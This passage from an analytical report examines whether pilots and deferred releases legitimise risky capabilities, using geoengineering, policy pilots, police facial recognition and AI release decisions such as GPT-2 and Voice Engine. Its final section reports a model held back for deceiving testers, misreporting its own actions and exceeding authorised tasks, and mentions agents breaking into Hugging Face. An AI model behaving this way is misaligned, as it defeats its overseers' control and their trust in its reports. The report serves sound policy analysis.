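Funding still grew. SPICE had a budget of about £1.6 million, and 13 years after its test was cancelled, the UK committed about 35 times as much to a programme that includes outdoor experiments. Hugh Hunt, an engineer who worked on SPICE's balloon, leads one of ARIA's projects. This supports the idea that researchers with a stake in a technology continue to work on it despite setbacks. But a successful first test can't explain the increase in funding, because there wasn't one. The simpler explanation is that governments had become more worried about global warming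 in the meantime.

Stardust shows how a pause by universities can leave the field to others. Harvard published its plans and appointed an outside advisory committee, which recommended postponing the flight. A company with private investors, such as Stardust, has less reason to give its critics a similar chance to delay its work. Stardust has said it would deploy its product only for governments, but this is not reassuring, because its investors need some government to want the product.

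### Who opposes small experiments, and what happened at sea

*Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) is the broadest study of such disputes. It screened 44 experiments from 1990 onwards, some of which never got beyond planning, and examined 21 closely. These covered five early-stage technologies: fertilising the ocean, brightening clouds, injecting aerosols into the stratosphere, protecting ice, and spreading minerals that absorb carbon dioxide. For each experiment, it looked at how the scientists designed and governed the work, who objected and how, whether the organisers responded, and what the dispute meant for later research.

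Research on contested geoengineering experiments found that an alliance of environmental groups led the visible opposition, but scientists also argued fiercely among themselves. Organisers often rejected the label "geoengineering" and stressed local benefits such as restoring an ecosystem. Opponents used the label to express wider objections, such as to human arrogance towards nature or unfairness in carbon credit trading. More organisers were consulting the public, some more sincerely than others.

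Low and colleagues chose mainly experiments that had caused visible controversy, along with a few quiet ones that later proved important. Their cases can therefore show how opposition works, but not how often a small experiment provokes it or how often opponents win.

Ocean fertilisation is the most useful part of the study here, because scientists completed many of the experiments. It involves adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that tiny plants grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry the carbon down when they sink. Established scientific institutions ran about a dozen trials between 1993 and 2005 without much protest. Then companies saw a chance to sell carbon credits. In 2007 one of them, Planktos, announced that it would fertilise 10,000 square kilometres of sea near the Galápagos Islands. Protests stopped the plan and led two sets of treaty bodies to write guidelines for such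 experiments.

In 2009, environmental groups accused Germany of breaking those guidelines with a German-Indian expedition called Lohafex. The ministries in charge halted the experiment while they obtained independent opinions. These favoured the scientists, who finished their work within weeks. The scientists found that most of the carbon stayed in the water only temporarily. They said publicly that they doubted the method would store much, and commercial interest in it faded.

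Lohafex is a good counterexample to the claim that research creates unstoppable momentum. The scientists had strong professional reasons to want more experiments, but unfavourable evidence about the technology still reduced demand for it. Andow worried that a programme might stop responding to objections, but this one responded to evidence, perhaps because no large industry yet depended on the technology working.

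Ocean fertilisation didn't stop altogether. In 2012 Russ George, the entrepreneur behind Planktos, helped persuade an indigenous Haida community on Canada's Pacific coast to borrow C$2.5 million for another attempt. He told them that it would bring back their salmon and that they could sell carbon credits to repay the loan, which was wrong. The project fertilised an area of international waters before most critics knew about it. Researchers seeking acceptance for solar experiments denounced it as "rogue science", and the Haida removed George the following year. Later ventures have promoted "ocean nourishment" and avoided talk of geoengineering.

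### When is a field test worth doing?

If neither physical safety nor a general fear of slippery slopes can settle which tests should go ahead, somebody has to judge each one individually. In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O’Loughlin and Visioni propose four considerations rather than a formula: scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. They want researchers and funders to keep revising their judgements as new data arrive and ethical and political circumstances change.

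Their argument rests mainly on how useful the experiments would be. Almost everything scientists know about the effects of stratospheric aerosols comes from climate models, which disagree about regional rainfall, ozone and other side effects. They disagree partly because they have to approximate processes too small for them to simulate, such as how particles form and clump together. A balloon carrying a few hundred grams of material could help improve those approximations, but it couldn't show what years of spraying would do to the monsoon. A test is therefore worth doing only if it answers a question that modellers have.

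O'Loughlin and Visioni separate experiments, which reduce a specific uncertainty in the models, from feasibility tests, which show whether equipment works, such as checking how high an aircraft can fly with its load. They admit that the boundary can be fuzzy, since finding that a nozzle cannot produce droplets of the right size may also change what scientists put into their models.

Critics should worry more about feasibility tests than experiments, because a feasibility test makes deployment easier even if it teaches nobody anything about the risks. SPICE would have been a feasibility test, although its hose would have sprayed only water. SCoPEx was closer to an experiment, although it planned to release actual particles. Opponents who judged the two projects by what they released would have worried more about SCoPEx, even though SPICE would have done more to make deployment easier.

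The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann made a related objection to ARIA in a 2025 letter to *The Guardian*. They argued that field trials could not answer the most important questions about global deployment, and that even small trials might develop a technology for somebody else to use. O’Loughlin and Visioni reply that this overlooks the narrower scientific purpose of some trials. Their reply answers only the first objection, because a trial can improve a climate model and also help a reckless government. None of the four considerations in their framework directly addresses what other people might do with the results. The framework also assumes that research on solar geoengineering is worthwhile, which many opponents dispute.

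### What the two fields have in common

Research in solar geoengineering continued after a test was cancelled, and completed tests in virology and at sea did not automatically lead to wide use. This counts against the view that the first small experiment determines what follows. In both fields, people with a stake in the work did more to keep it going than any particular result. The bird flu researchers declared a pause on their own work, argued for ending it and later obtained two of the few approvals available.

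Familiarity is the mechanism with the least support, because opponents of small experiments became better organised instead of getting used to them. The groups that formed to fight Planktos went on to oppose other technologies. A proposed Swedish balloon flight met resistance that the early ocean trials had not, even though it would have released nothing. As in Volokh's example of raising a tax in ten small steps, each new proposal gave alert critics another chance to object.

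It is harder to say whether the demonstrations created imitators. The Haida project came after Planktos, but the same man was behind both. The survey of biosafety professionals might mean that many laboratories followed Fouchier and Kawaoka, or only that many respondents misread a definition. A handful of solar projects and one pair of virus studies are too few to settle the question, and nobody has yet deployed solar geoengineering on a scale that would show whether early tests made it more likely.

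When researchers held back, it was usually because they needed someone else's money or permission. Kawaoka waited for his American funder, while Fouchier restarted the work that other funders paid for. Harvard needed a Swedish launch site, and the University of Washington needed a city council's consent. An AI company that raises its own capital and runs its model on computers it controls or rents is more like Stardust.

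## What usually follows a pilot project?

Bird flu research and solar geoengineering became well known because they were controversial, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary pilots end. Researchers have studied larger numbers of pilots in Chinese economic policy and American industrial technology, and have followed a few English ones closely. Most of these pilots tested things with little potential for misuse, but they still give some idea of how often a trial leads to general use and how much that depends on its results.

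### English pilots that were not only tests

In 2003 a British Cabinet Office review defined a pilot as a rigorous early evaluation of a policy that the government could still change in response to the evidence. The review found that many government pilots did not fit this definition.

*The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) examines three Department of Health programmes, drawing on 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. In one programme, 13 local authorities gave people who needed social care a budget to buy their own services. Evaluators randomly assigned people to get a budget or continue with the usual services. Less than a year into the programme, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would soon become national policy. The local authorities then had to prepare for the new policy while explaining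 to people in the comparison group why they could not have a budget yet. The trial continued, but its result could no longer determine whether the policy went ahead.

It was also the cheapest of the three programmes, with a budget of £5 million against £30 million and £60 million for the others (Ettelt and Mays, 2014, *Policy piloting as policy learning*). A wish to justify money already spent is therefore a poor explanation for the minister's haste.

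The £30 million programme tested equipment for monitoring patients at home, in a randomised trial with over 6,000 participants. A randomised trial is meant for cases where nobody yet knows whether the treatment works. But the department also paid for a network that encouraged health service organisations to consider investing in the equipment. Some managers at the three test sites thought the department had picked them to show others how to use it, and were surprised to learn that they were part of an experiment. Interviewees said that a main reason for running such an ambitious trial was to win over sceptical professionals.

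In the largest programme, 29 local partnerships set up more than 600 projects to keep older people out of hospital. The department first wanted to learn which kinds of project suited which places. It later asked the evaluators to measure whether the programme as a whole worked. By then they could no longer select comparison groups, so they had to construct one from a national household survey.

Ettelt and colleagues distinguish four purposes in these pilots: to test whether a policy works, to start implementing it, to show others how to implement it, and to learn how to run it. Only the first requires real doubt about whether the policy is a good idea. Officials pursued several purposes at once and changed them along the way.

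Three programmes are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers chose ones that officials were comfortable discussing. But all three had thorough independent evaluations, which most pilots lack. If a minister could decide before the evidence was in on one of these, the same could probably happen at least as easily to a pilot with a weaker evaluation.

### China's 633 experiments

Since the 1980s, China's central government has tried out policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them to the whole country. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identifies 633 of these experiments in 19,812 government documents issued between 1980 and 2020, on subjects ranging from carbon trading to farm insurance. About 54 per cent became national policy. The government rarely cancelled the others openly and usually just stopped extending them to new places.

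Nearly half of the experiments never became national policy, even though the central government had considered all of them fairly promising at the start. One reform of county finances spread to 1,246 counties over more than a decade and still was not adopted nationally. Carbon trading was adopted nationally after a single round of trials in seven cities and provinces, all among the most developed in the country.

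The choice of rich places was typical. Wang and Yang found that in 80.7 per cent of experiments, average income per head in the year before was higher in the test sites than elsewhere. The government's planning commission says that test sites should be fairly representative. But local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were more likely to be promoted, and they joined more experiments when their prospects of promotion were good. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned that province 28.8 per cent more experiments.

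Local officials also tried harder than usual during experiments. Counties testing a policy raised their spending in the relevant area by about 5 per cent, but other counties did not do the same when the policy later reached them.

A careful government could allow for all this when it judged the results. To find out whether China's did, Wang and Yang looked at windfalls that some counties received from converting farmland for building. These windfalls depended on the slope of the counties' land and on national interest rates, so they are not evidence of whether, for example, a health policy works. Yet policies were more likely to go national if their test sites had happened to receive one. This is the study's best evidence that the government mistook good fortune for a good policy. When policies went national, places that resembled the test sites gained the most from them. In the version that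 the *Journal of Political Economy* later published, Wang and Yang (2025) again conclude that the central government is "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting its experiments.

### Which American technologies spread

A pilot can also promote a technology. Baer, Johnson and Merrow (1976), in *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects*, examined 24 projects for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The US government had partly funded them all, hoping that industry or local government would adopt the technology. They included early nuclear power stations, an artificial knee, a desalination plant, and small driverless cars that ran on a track at West Virginia University.

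The U.S. Department of Energy's *Demonstration Project as a Procedure for Accelerating the Application of New Technology* (1978), written by a task force made up mainly of business executives, reports that seven of the 24 technologies demonstrated spread significantly and at least five projects failed. The successful projects had much in common. Engineers had solved the main technical problems beforehand. A company or local agency, rather than the federal government, had proposed the project and paid part of the cost. Manufacturers and buyers for similar products already existed and helped to plan the demonstration, and nobody had imposed a tight deadline.

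The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (1978), written for Congress by RAND staff, adds that technologies with serious unsolved problems hardly spread at all. Projects that got more than 90 per cent of their money from the federal government also did badly. None of the technologies spread if their demonstrations had strict deadlines, which politicians usually set for reasons that had little to do with the technology.

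Most of these features are signs that people wanted the technology before anybody demonstrated it. Baer and colleagues concluded that technologies spread through "market pull" more than "technology push", and that demonstrations did little to overcome institutional barriers. Demonstrations seldom create demand, which limits how much a pilot can legitimise a capability.

A pilot project can affect existing demand, though, in ways its results don't justify. At the desalination plant in Freeport, Texas, engineers kept stopping the machinery to improve it. They succeeded, but possible buyers took the interruptions as a sign the process was unreliable, and nobody adopted it. The driverless cars had the opposite effect. They cost over $60 million, but once they ran reliably they created political pressure for more such systems. The task force attributed this to citizens and congressmen examining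 costs less closely than investors would.

It is difficult to decide what counts as the spread of a piloted technology. The Department of Energy's task force listed a mechanical rubbish truck from Scottsdale, Arizona, among the successes. The Office of Technology Assessment described the same truck's spread as piecemeal and disappointing, because no manufacturer would sell it.

### The selection problem

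The task force also asked how many of the successes owed anything to the demonstrations. It thought the government could take credit for at most three, which probably needed federal money to get started. Another three might have spread without help. Companies and agencies had proposed projects they expected to succeed, so many would probably have succeeded anyway.

The same problem affects any attempt to judge pilots by what follows them. Suppose a government is considering 100 policies. It likes 50 and will adopt 70 per cent of those. It has doubts about the other 50 and will adopt 20 per cent of those. Running a pilot doesn't change either rate, and the government runs pilots mostly for the policies it likes.

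| | With a pilot | Adopted | Without a pilot | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies the government likes | 40 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Policies it doubts | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All policies | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |

The government adopts policies with a pilot twice as often as policies without one, although the pilots have no effect on adoption. An observer who knew which policies the government had liked from the start could see this by comparing piloted and unpiloted policies that it had liked equally, but outsiders seldom have that information.

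Those initial preferences are rarely visible, but in about three in ten Chinese experiments the central government published a timetable for national adoption before the trial began. According to Wang and Yang, 62 per cent of these became national policy, compared with 36 per cent of the others. (Together these figures imply an overall rate of about 44 per cent, lower than the 54 per cent given for all experiments, perhaps because one calculation includes experiments that were still running.) The government's earlier intentions therefore predicted much of what happened, though more than a third of the policies with a timetable never became national policy.

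Selection can also work the other way. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that a demonstration is often a compromise between people who want a large programme and people who want nothing. A policy that is piloted only because it lacks the support to go ahead has worse prospects than most, so if it succeeds, the pilot may have helped.

### Stockholm's trial and what changed people's minds

Stockholm's congestion charge began as a compromise of this kind. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic leader had promised not to introduce one, but the Green Party made a trial a condition of supporting the Social Democrats in national government. From January to July 2006, drivers paid to enter or leave the inner city on weekdays. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended.

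Only about a third of residents had supported the charge shortly before the trial. In a referendum that September, 53 per cent of the city's voters favoured keeping it, though several surrounding municipalities held their own votes and opposed it. The charge returned permanently in August 2007, and within a few years about 70 per cent of residents supported it.

People may have learned from seeing traffic fall and then rise again, or they may have grown used to the charge. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton tried to separate these explanations in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2016) by surveying Gothenburg residents before and after the city introduced a charge in 2013. Support rose there too, but changes in what residents believed about the charge's effects, or in what it cost them, did not explain the rise. The researchers attributed it mainly to a preference for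 whatever arrangement is already in place.

The Gothenburg charge was not a pilot, and the finding may not apply to Stockholm, where the traffic reduction was more visible. The finding is still some of the best evidence that familiarity alone can raise support, though opponents of geoengineering tests showed little sign of this effect. Most drivers encounter a toll every day, whereas few people will ever knowingly encounter a restricted hacking model, so familiarity may matter less for such a model, except among the security staff who use it.

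Stockholm's congestion charge trial had a fixed end date and a vote afterwards, and the authorities switched the charge off when the trial ended. Gothenburg's voters rejected their congestion charge in an advisory referendum in 2014, but the city kept it.

### Police trials of live facial recognition

Live facial recognition is closer to the AI models in question than a road toll is. A camera scans the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with a list of people the police are looking for. The same system can find a violent suspect or track everyone who attends a protest.

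The Metropolitan Police in London ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, starting at the Notting Hill Carnival. South Wales Police began in 2017 and used the technology about 50 times in two years. At the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, the system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong.

Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six London trials. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) covers 42 matches by the software. Officers dismissed 16 of these as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. The system was therefore demonstrably right in eight of the 42 cases. The police preferred to divide false alerts by the total number of faces scanned, most of which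 the system had correctly ignored, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand.

Fussey and Murray were as concerned about the design of the trials as about their accuracy. The police had planned them mainly to answer technical questions, and had given less thought to whether the technology was necessary or useful. Officers also made real arrests during what the force described as research, which made it unclear whether members of the public had agreed to take part. Ettelt and colleagues found the same mixture of purposes in health policy, but people in the police trials could also be arrested. Fussey and Murray concluded that a court might well find the trials unlawful. In January 2020, six months after their report, the Metropolitan Police announced that it would start using the technology operationally.

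A court did intervene that August, in the Welsh case. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the cameras had scanned his face while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. The Court of Appeal upheld his claim on three grounds: the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, the force's assessment of the effects on data protection was inadequate, and the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

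Bridges won, but the court did not ban the technology, and it rejected the argument that the intrusion on him was out of proportion to the benefits. The ruling therefore left police forces with a list of faults to correct. The College of Policing published national guidance in 2022, and South Wales Police resumed using the cameras that year. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between ethnic groups at the settings the police used, although the software was more likely to misidentify black people at looser settings.

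### From ten trials to fifty vans

Use then grew quickly. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police deployed live facial recognition 203 times, scanned more than 3 million faces and made 962 arrests, according to its annual report. It recorded ten false alerts, eight of which involved black people. In August 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, provided ten vans fitted with the technology for seven other forces to share. In January 2026 it announced that the number of vans would rise to 50, so that every force in England and Wales could use them.

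Parliament had still not passed a law specific to the technology. Forces relied on their general powers, the national guidance, and ordinary law on human rights, equality and data protection. The government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025 and announced the larger fleet before the consultation had closed. The decision to expand individual budgets also came before the process meant to inform it had finished.

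Some of the growth reflects learning. The software became far more accurate, independent scientists tested it, and a court forced the police to write better rules. But accuracy was only one of the objections, and a system that never made a mistake would still let the police track people at a protest. Fussey and Murray had also asked whether the police needed the technology at all. A count of arrests doesn't show whether they did, since it leaves out how many of those people the police would have found by other means.

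The trials do not explain all of the expansion. The police wanted the technology before they tried it, a supplier was ready to sell it, and governments of both main parties supported it. By the RAND criteria, the technology was a strong candidate to spread even without a trial.

### The companies that held back

While British forces were running trials, several American companies decided not to sell facial recognition to some or all customers. Three of the decisions came within days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

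| Company | What it held back | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2018, said its cloud business would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition | When it might start |
| IBM | In 2020, stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition | Other biometric work, including a 2023 Home Office contract for a system that matches faces |
| Amazon | In 2020, barred police from using its face-matching software for a year, and in 2021 extended the ban indefinitely | Other customers, including groups that look for missing children |
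| Microsoft | In 2020, said it would not sell to US police until a national law governed the technology | Police forces in other countries |

These pauses were weak signals, because they seem to have cost the companies little. Microsoft said it had not been selling to American police, and IBM's business in this area was reportedly small. The pauses also did not affect the British trials, since both forces bought their software from NEC, a Japanese company.

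In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that the company had built a facial recognition tool but withheld it because people could use it in a very bad way. In January 2020 the journalist Kashmir Hill revealed in *The New York Times* that a small start-up, Clearview AI, was selling a similar tool. Clearview had copied about 3 billion photographs from Facebook and other websites without permission, so that a police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and find out who it was. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the tool in the past year.

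Clearview used free 30-day trials for officers simply as a sales technique, and found many of those customers this way. Officers who liked the tool then asked their departments to pay for it.

The large companies' pauses of June 2020 cannot have created Clearview, which started in 2017 and was selling to the police by 2019, when Amazon was selling to them as well. Amazon's software searched a police force's own photographs, whereas Clearview supplied billions of photographs itself. Only Google's earlier decision to hold back could have left an opening for Clearview, and nobody knows whether a Google product would have kept Clearview out of the market or shown it that such a business was possible.

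Like Stardust in solar geoengineering, Clearview went ahead while more cautious organisations held back. Courts and regulators later imposed limits on it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. It could still sell to the police, and in 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches.

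### What can one infer about AI releases?

The Chinese figure of 54 per cent is no use as a forecast for AI. Governments there were deciding about public policies they had chosen to try, whereas a developer is deciding whether to sell a product. The RAND criteria are more helpful, and suggest that a model like Mythos Preview would spread quickly under almost any release plan. Mythos Preview already worked, many organisations were willing to pay for it, and its developer had an established business selling similar models. Critics who treat wider access after a pilot as proof of a slippery slope therefore make the mistake in the worked example.

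Developers can make a similar mistake about safety. Anthropic's first partners were among the most capable software organisations, and they had free credits. A town council or small hospital with the same model would probably find fewer flaws and take longer to fix them, just as China's poorer counties gained less from policies tested in rich ones. Vetted users are also poor evidence about misuse, because the developer chose them for being unlikely to attack anyone. A year without incidents among 50 vetted organisations would show that the vetting had worked, but it would provide very little evidence about what would happen after a general release.

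Some warning signs are recognisable even when no one knows what would have happened without the pilot. One is an announcement of wider access before the results are in, as with individual budgets and the police vans. Another is the use of a test as an advertisement. The Department of Energy's task force advised sponsors to run experiments quietly, under sceptical managers who expected some disappointments, and to save publicity and confidence for products they already knew to work. A developer that announces a pilot with a list of famous partners is promoting it in the way the task force recommended for proven products. If the developer also presents the pilot as a safety test, it will be under pressure to report that the test went well.

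Outside scrutiny made a difference in the police trials, but it depended on laws that already bound the police. Bridges could sue because human rights and equality law applies to public bodies. It is less clear who could bring a similar case against a private developer over its choice of customers, or on what grounds.

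## What have AI developers' deferrals achieved?

Few outsiders can make a private developer hold back a model, so developers have mostly made that decision themselves, starting with OpenAI, which held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. A developer can defer a capability by not training the model, or it can train the model and defer only its release as a product. Most of the best-known deferrals have been of the second kind, which lets the developer still use the model internally and build the next one from it.

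### GPT-2's four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and found that it could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, said the company was releasing a much smaller model and withholding the full one because it feared malicious uses. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI did not decide on a staged release of the larger versions until May.

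| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | 24% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | 52% | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector and an updated report |

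In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) list the uses OpenAI feared, such as fake news and impersonation by email. They write that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study each model size before releasing the next, and the public time to get used to being "a little more" mistrustful of what it read.

OpenAI used the delay for research, much of it by four universities and institutes that had access to the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the model's articles at an average of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised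 about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, though it had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

OpenAI treated the small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the largest model. That comparison is a sound measure of what the last stage added, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But OpenAI had itself released that version in August, and the increase since the May version was 0.84, more than four times as large. A developer that compares each stage only with the one before can accept a large total increase through a series of small ones.

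By August, before the last stage of the release, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a similar model that month, partly to show that replication was feasible. By November several larger models were available. OpenAI acknowledged this but said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a "test case of a full staged release". By then the delay mostly served to demonstrate the method and protected hardly anyone from the model. OpenAI had changed the purpose of the exercise partway through, as had the officials who ran the English health pilots.

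OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but nobody writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If they were right, OpenAI's warning alerted the people it was worried about to the possibility of misuse, though those people seemed to lack the skill to do much.

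### Publicity, and whether others followed

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking that coverage. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, complained that OpenAI was hyping its work and spreading fear while making the results harder to reproduce. Journalists had seen the model before most researchers could. OpenAI also had a reason to want attention, since it set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July.

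None of this proves that the concern was insincere. OpenAI paid for nine months of research that it could have skipped if it had only wanted publicity. But it had no product to sell at the time, so the delay cost it little revenue and is weak evidence of its intentions.

Several developers followed the example at first. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, declined to release a large model of its own. The start-up AI21 limited its public demo to a model equivalent in size to those already available. Salesforce, by contrast, published its large model with an analysis of the social effects.

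Staged release did not become a general rule. Solaiman (2023) found that some experts still recommended it but that there was no standard length for the stages. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, as a hosted service from 2020 and never published the weights. Hosting let OpenAI charge users and keep control of the model, which the staged release of GPT-2 had not.

The practice of giving selected outsiders early access outlasted staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, warned that outside testers may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results, and suggested that a neutral board should choose them. OpenAI had chosen its own four partners, after long negotiations with each. It also struggled to coordinate with other laboratories. Before the announcement it did not know how soon they would have similar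 models, and afterwards it could seldom find out how far they had got in replicating its work.

### Claude, LaMDA and the launch of ChatGPT

Google and Anthropic both had capable chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Google announced LaMDA, a model for conversation, in May 2021. Google's managers worried about false and offensive answers, and the company waited until August 2022 to let a limited number of people try LaMDA, in an app that confined it to a few set tasks. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had pressed Google to release a chatbot, left in 2021. They founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022.

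Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that, to avoid speeding up progress, the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Anyone in the many countries OpenAI served could sign up, and more than a million people did so within five days, so the release was not a limited demonstration despite its name. The label was a warning about mistakes and put no cap on the number of users. Developers could already pay to use closely related OpenAI models, so ChatGPT wasn't a large technical advance. The main novelty for the public was a free and simple way to talk to such a model.

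Google and Anthropic, the other two companies, then released their chatbots. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's worry about false answers had been reasonable, but it released Bard in March anyway. Anthropic released Claude the same month and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

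Anthropic's condition for release was that other public models be nearly as good. A rule like this avoids pushing rivals forward, but the delay ends once one rival ignores the rule and releases a comparable model, even if nobody has made the technology safer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the decision in a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV. He said he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He thought the world had "gained a few months", and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result. He has an interest in presenting his company as self-sacrificing, and he was speaking more than three years later. But Anthropic's 2023 account gives the same sequence of events, and the commercial cost is plausible given how many people still use ChatGPT.

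A gain of a few months is also about what one would expect when several developers can release. Suppose three companies have a chatbot ready, and each has a 10 per cent chance of launching it in any month. On average, the first launch comes after 3.7 months. If one company commits to waiting, the average rises to 5.3 months, and if two do, to 10. One company's restraint therefore delays the first launch by about a month and a half, and the second company's adds nearly five months more. The example assumes that the remaining companies don't change their plans in response. The gain would be smaller if they launched sooner to get ahead of the companies that were waiting, and larger if the others' caution led them to wait longer too.

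Google's delay may have mattered more than Anthropic's, because Google had more users and waited longer. It is also harder to call restraint, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google was protecting the public or its existing business. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, which a chatbot might have undermined, and its executives told staff in December 2022 that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

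### Voice Engine

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company introduced it. From the summer of 2023, OpenAI showed the model privately to senior policymakers. It used the model to give ChatGPT a voice in September and to power a speech service for developers in November. Both products offered only preset voices, based on recordings of professional actors.

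When OpenAI announced a "small-scale preview" on 29 March 2024, it was already selling the model and withheld only one function, the ability to copy a voice of the customer's choice. A small group of partners could use that function, including a health system that used it to restore the speech of a young patient who had lost hers to a brain tumour.

The announcement replaced a wider launch. According to TechCrunch, as cited by BGR, OpenAI had planned to let 100 developers use the function from 7 March and had already set prices. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cited the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. The danger was real, since authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice before the state's primary, as Fortune (2024) noted in its report on the preview. But voice cloning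 was already the main business of start-ups such as ElevenLabs and Respeecher, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* pointed out, so anyone OpenAI turned away could go elsewhere.

OpenAI hoped that the preview would also encourage people to prepare. It urged banks, for example, to stop identifying customers by their voices. Sixteen months later, in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that he was alarmed that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints as proof of identity. Either they had needed more time, or the warning had not reached the people who could act on it.

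OpenAI has since widened access to its other speech products much further than to voice cloning. In August 2025 it opened a more advanced speech model to general use (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Releases Its Most Advanced AI Speech Model & Realtime API Updates*). That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to custom voices, but only for customers OpenAI considered eligible. By October 2026 any paying developer could create a new voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, but copying a real voice still required OpenAI's approval.

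OpenAI's developer guide requires the person whose voice is being copied to record a set consent statement, in a voice that matches the sample. This is one of two safeguards that OpenAI said in 2024 should accompany any broad deployment. The guide does not mention the other, a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to imitate, although OpenAI may check for them without advertising it. Access has grown slowly and at least one safeguard has become stronger, which fits restraint better than legitimisation. However, OpenAI gave up fairly little by holding back, because a company that wants a pleasant voice for its helpline can use a preset one.

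### GPT-6.1 Astra

In the earlier cases, the developers worried mainly about what people would do with a model or how rivals would react. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

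Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says that the cancelled model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less likely to give up on long jobs. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model's persistence when a task gets hard and its staying within its limits.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. It had promoted the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as its best-behaved model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48 per cent of cases when run without its usual safeguards. A successor that strayed more would have damaged that claim. A Senate subcommittee was also about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

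One day after news of the decision, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised it as nearly matching the older flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on coding and professional work for a fifth of the price. The release must have softened the commercial effect of cancelling the new flagship.

| Safety test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
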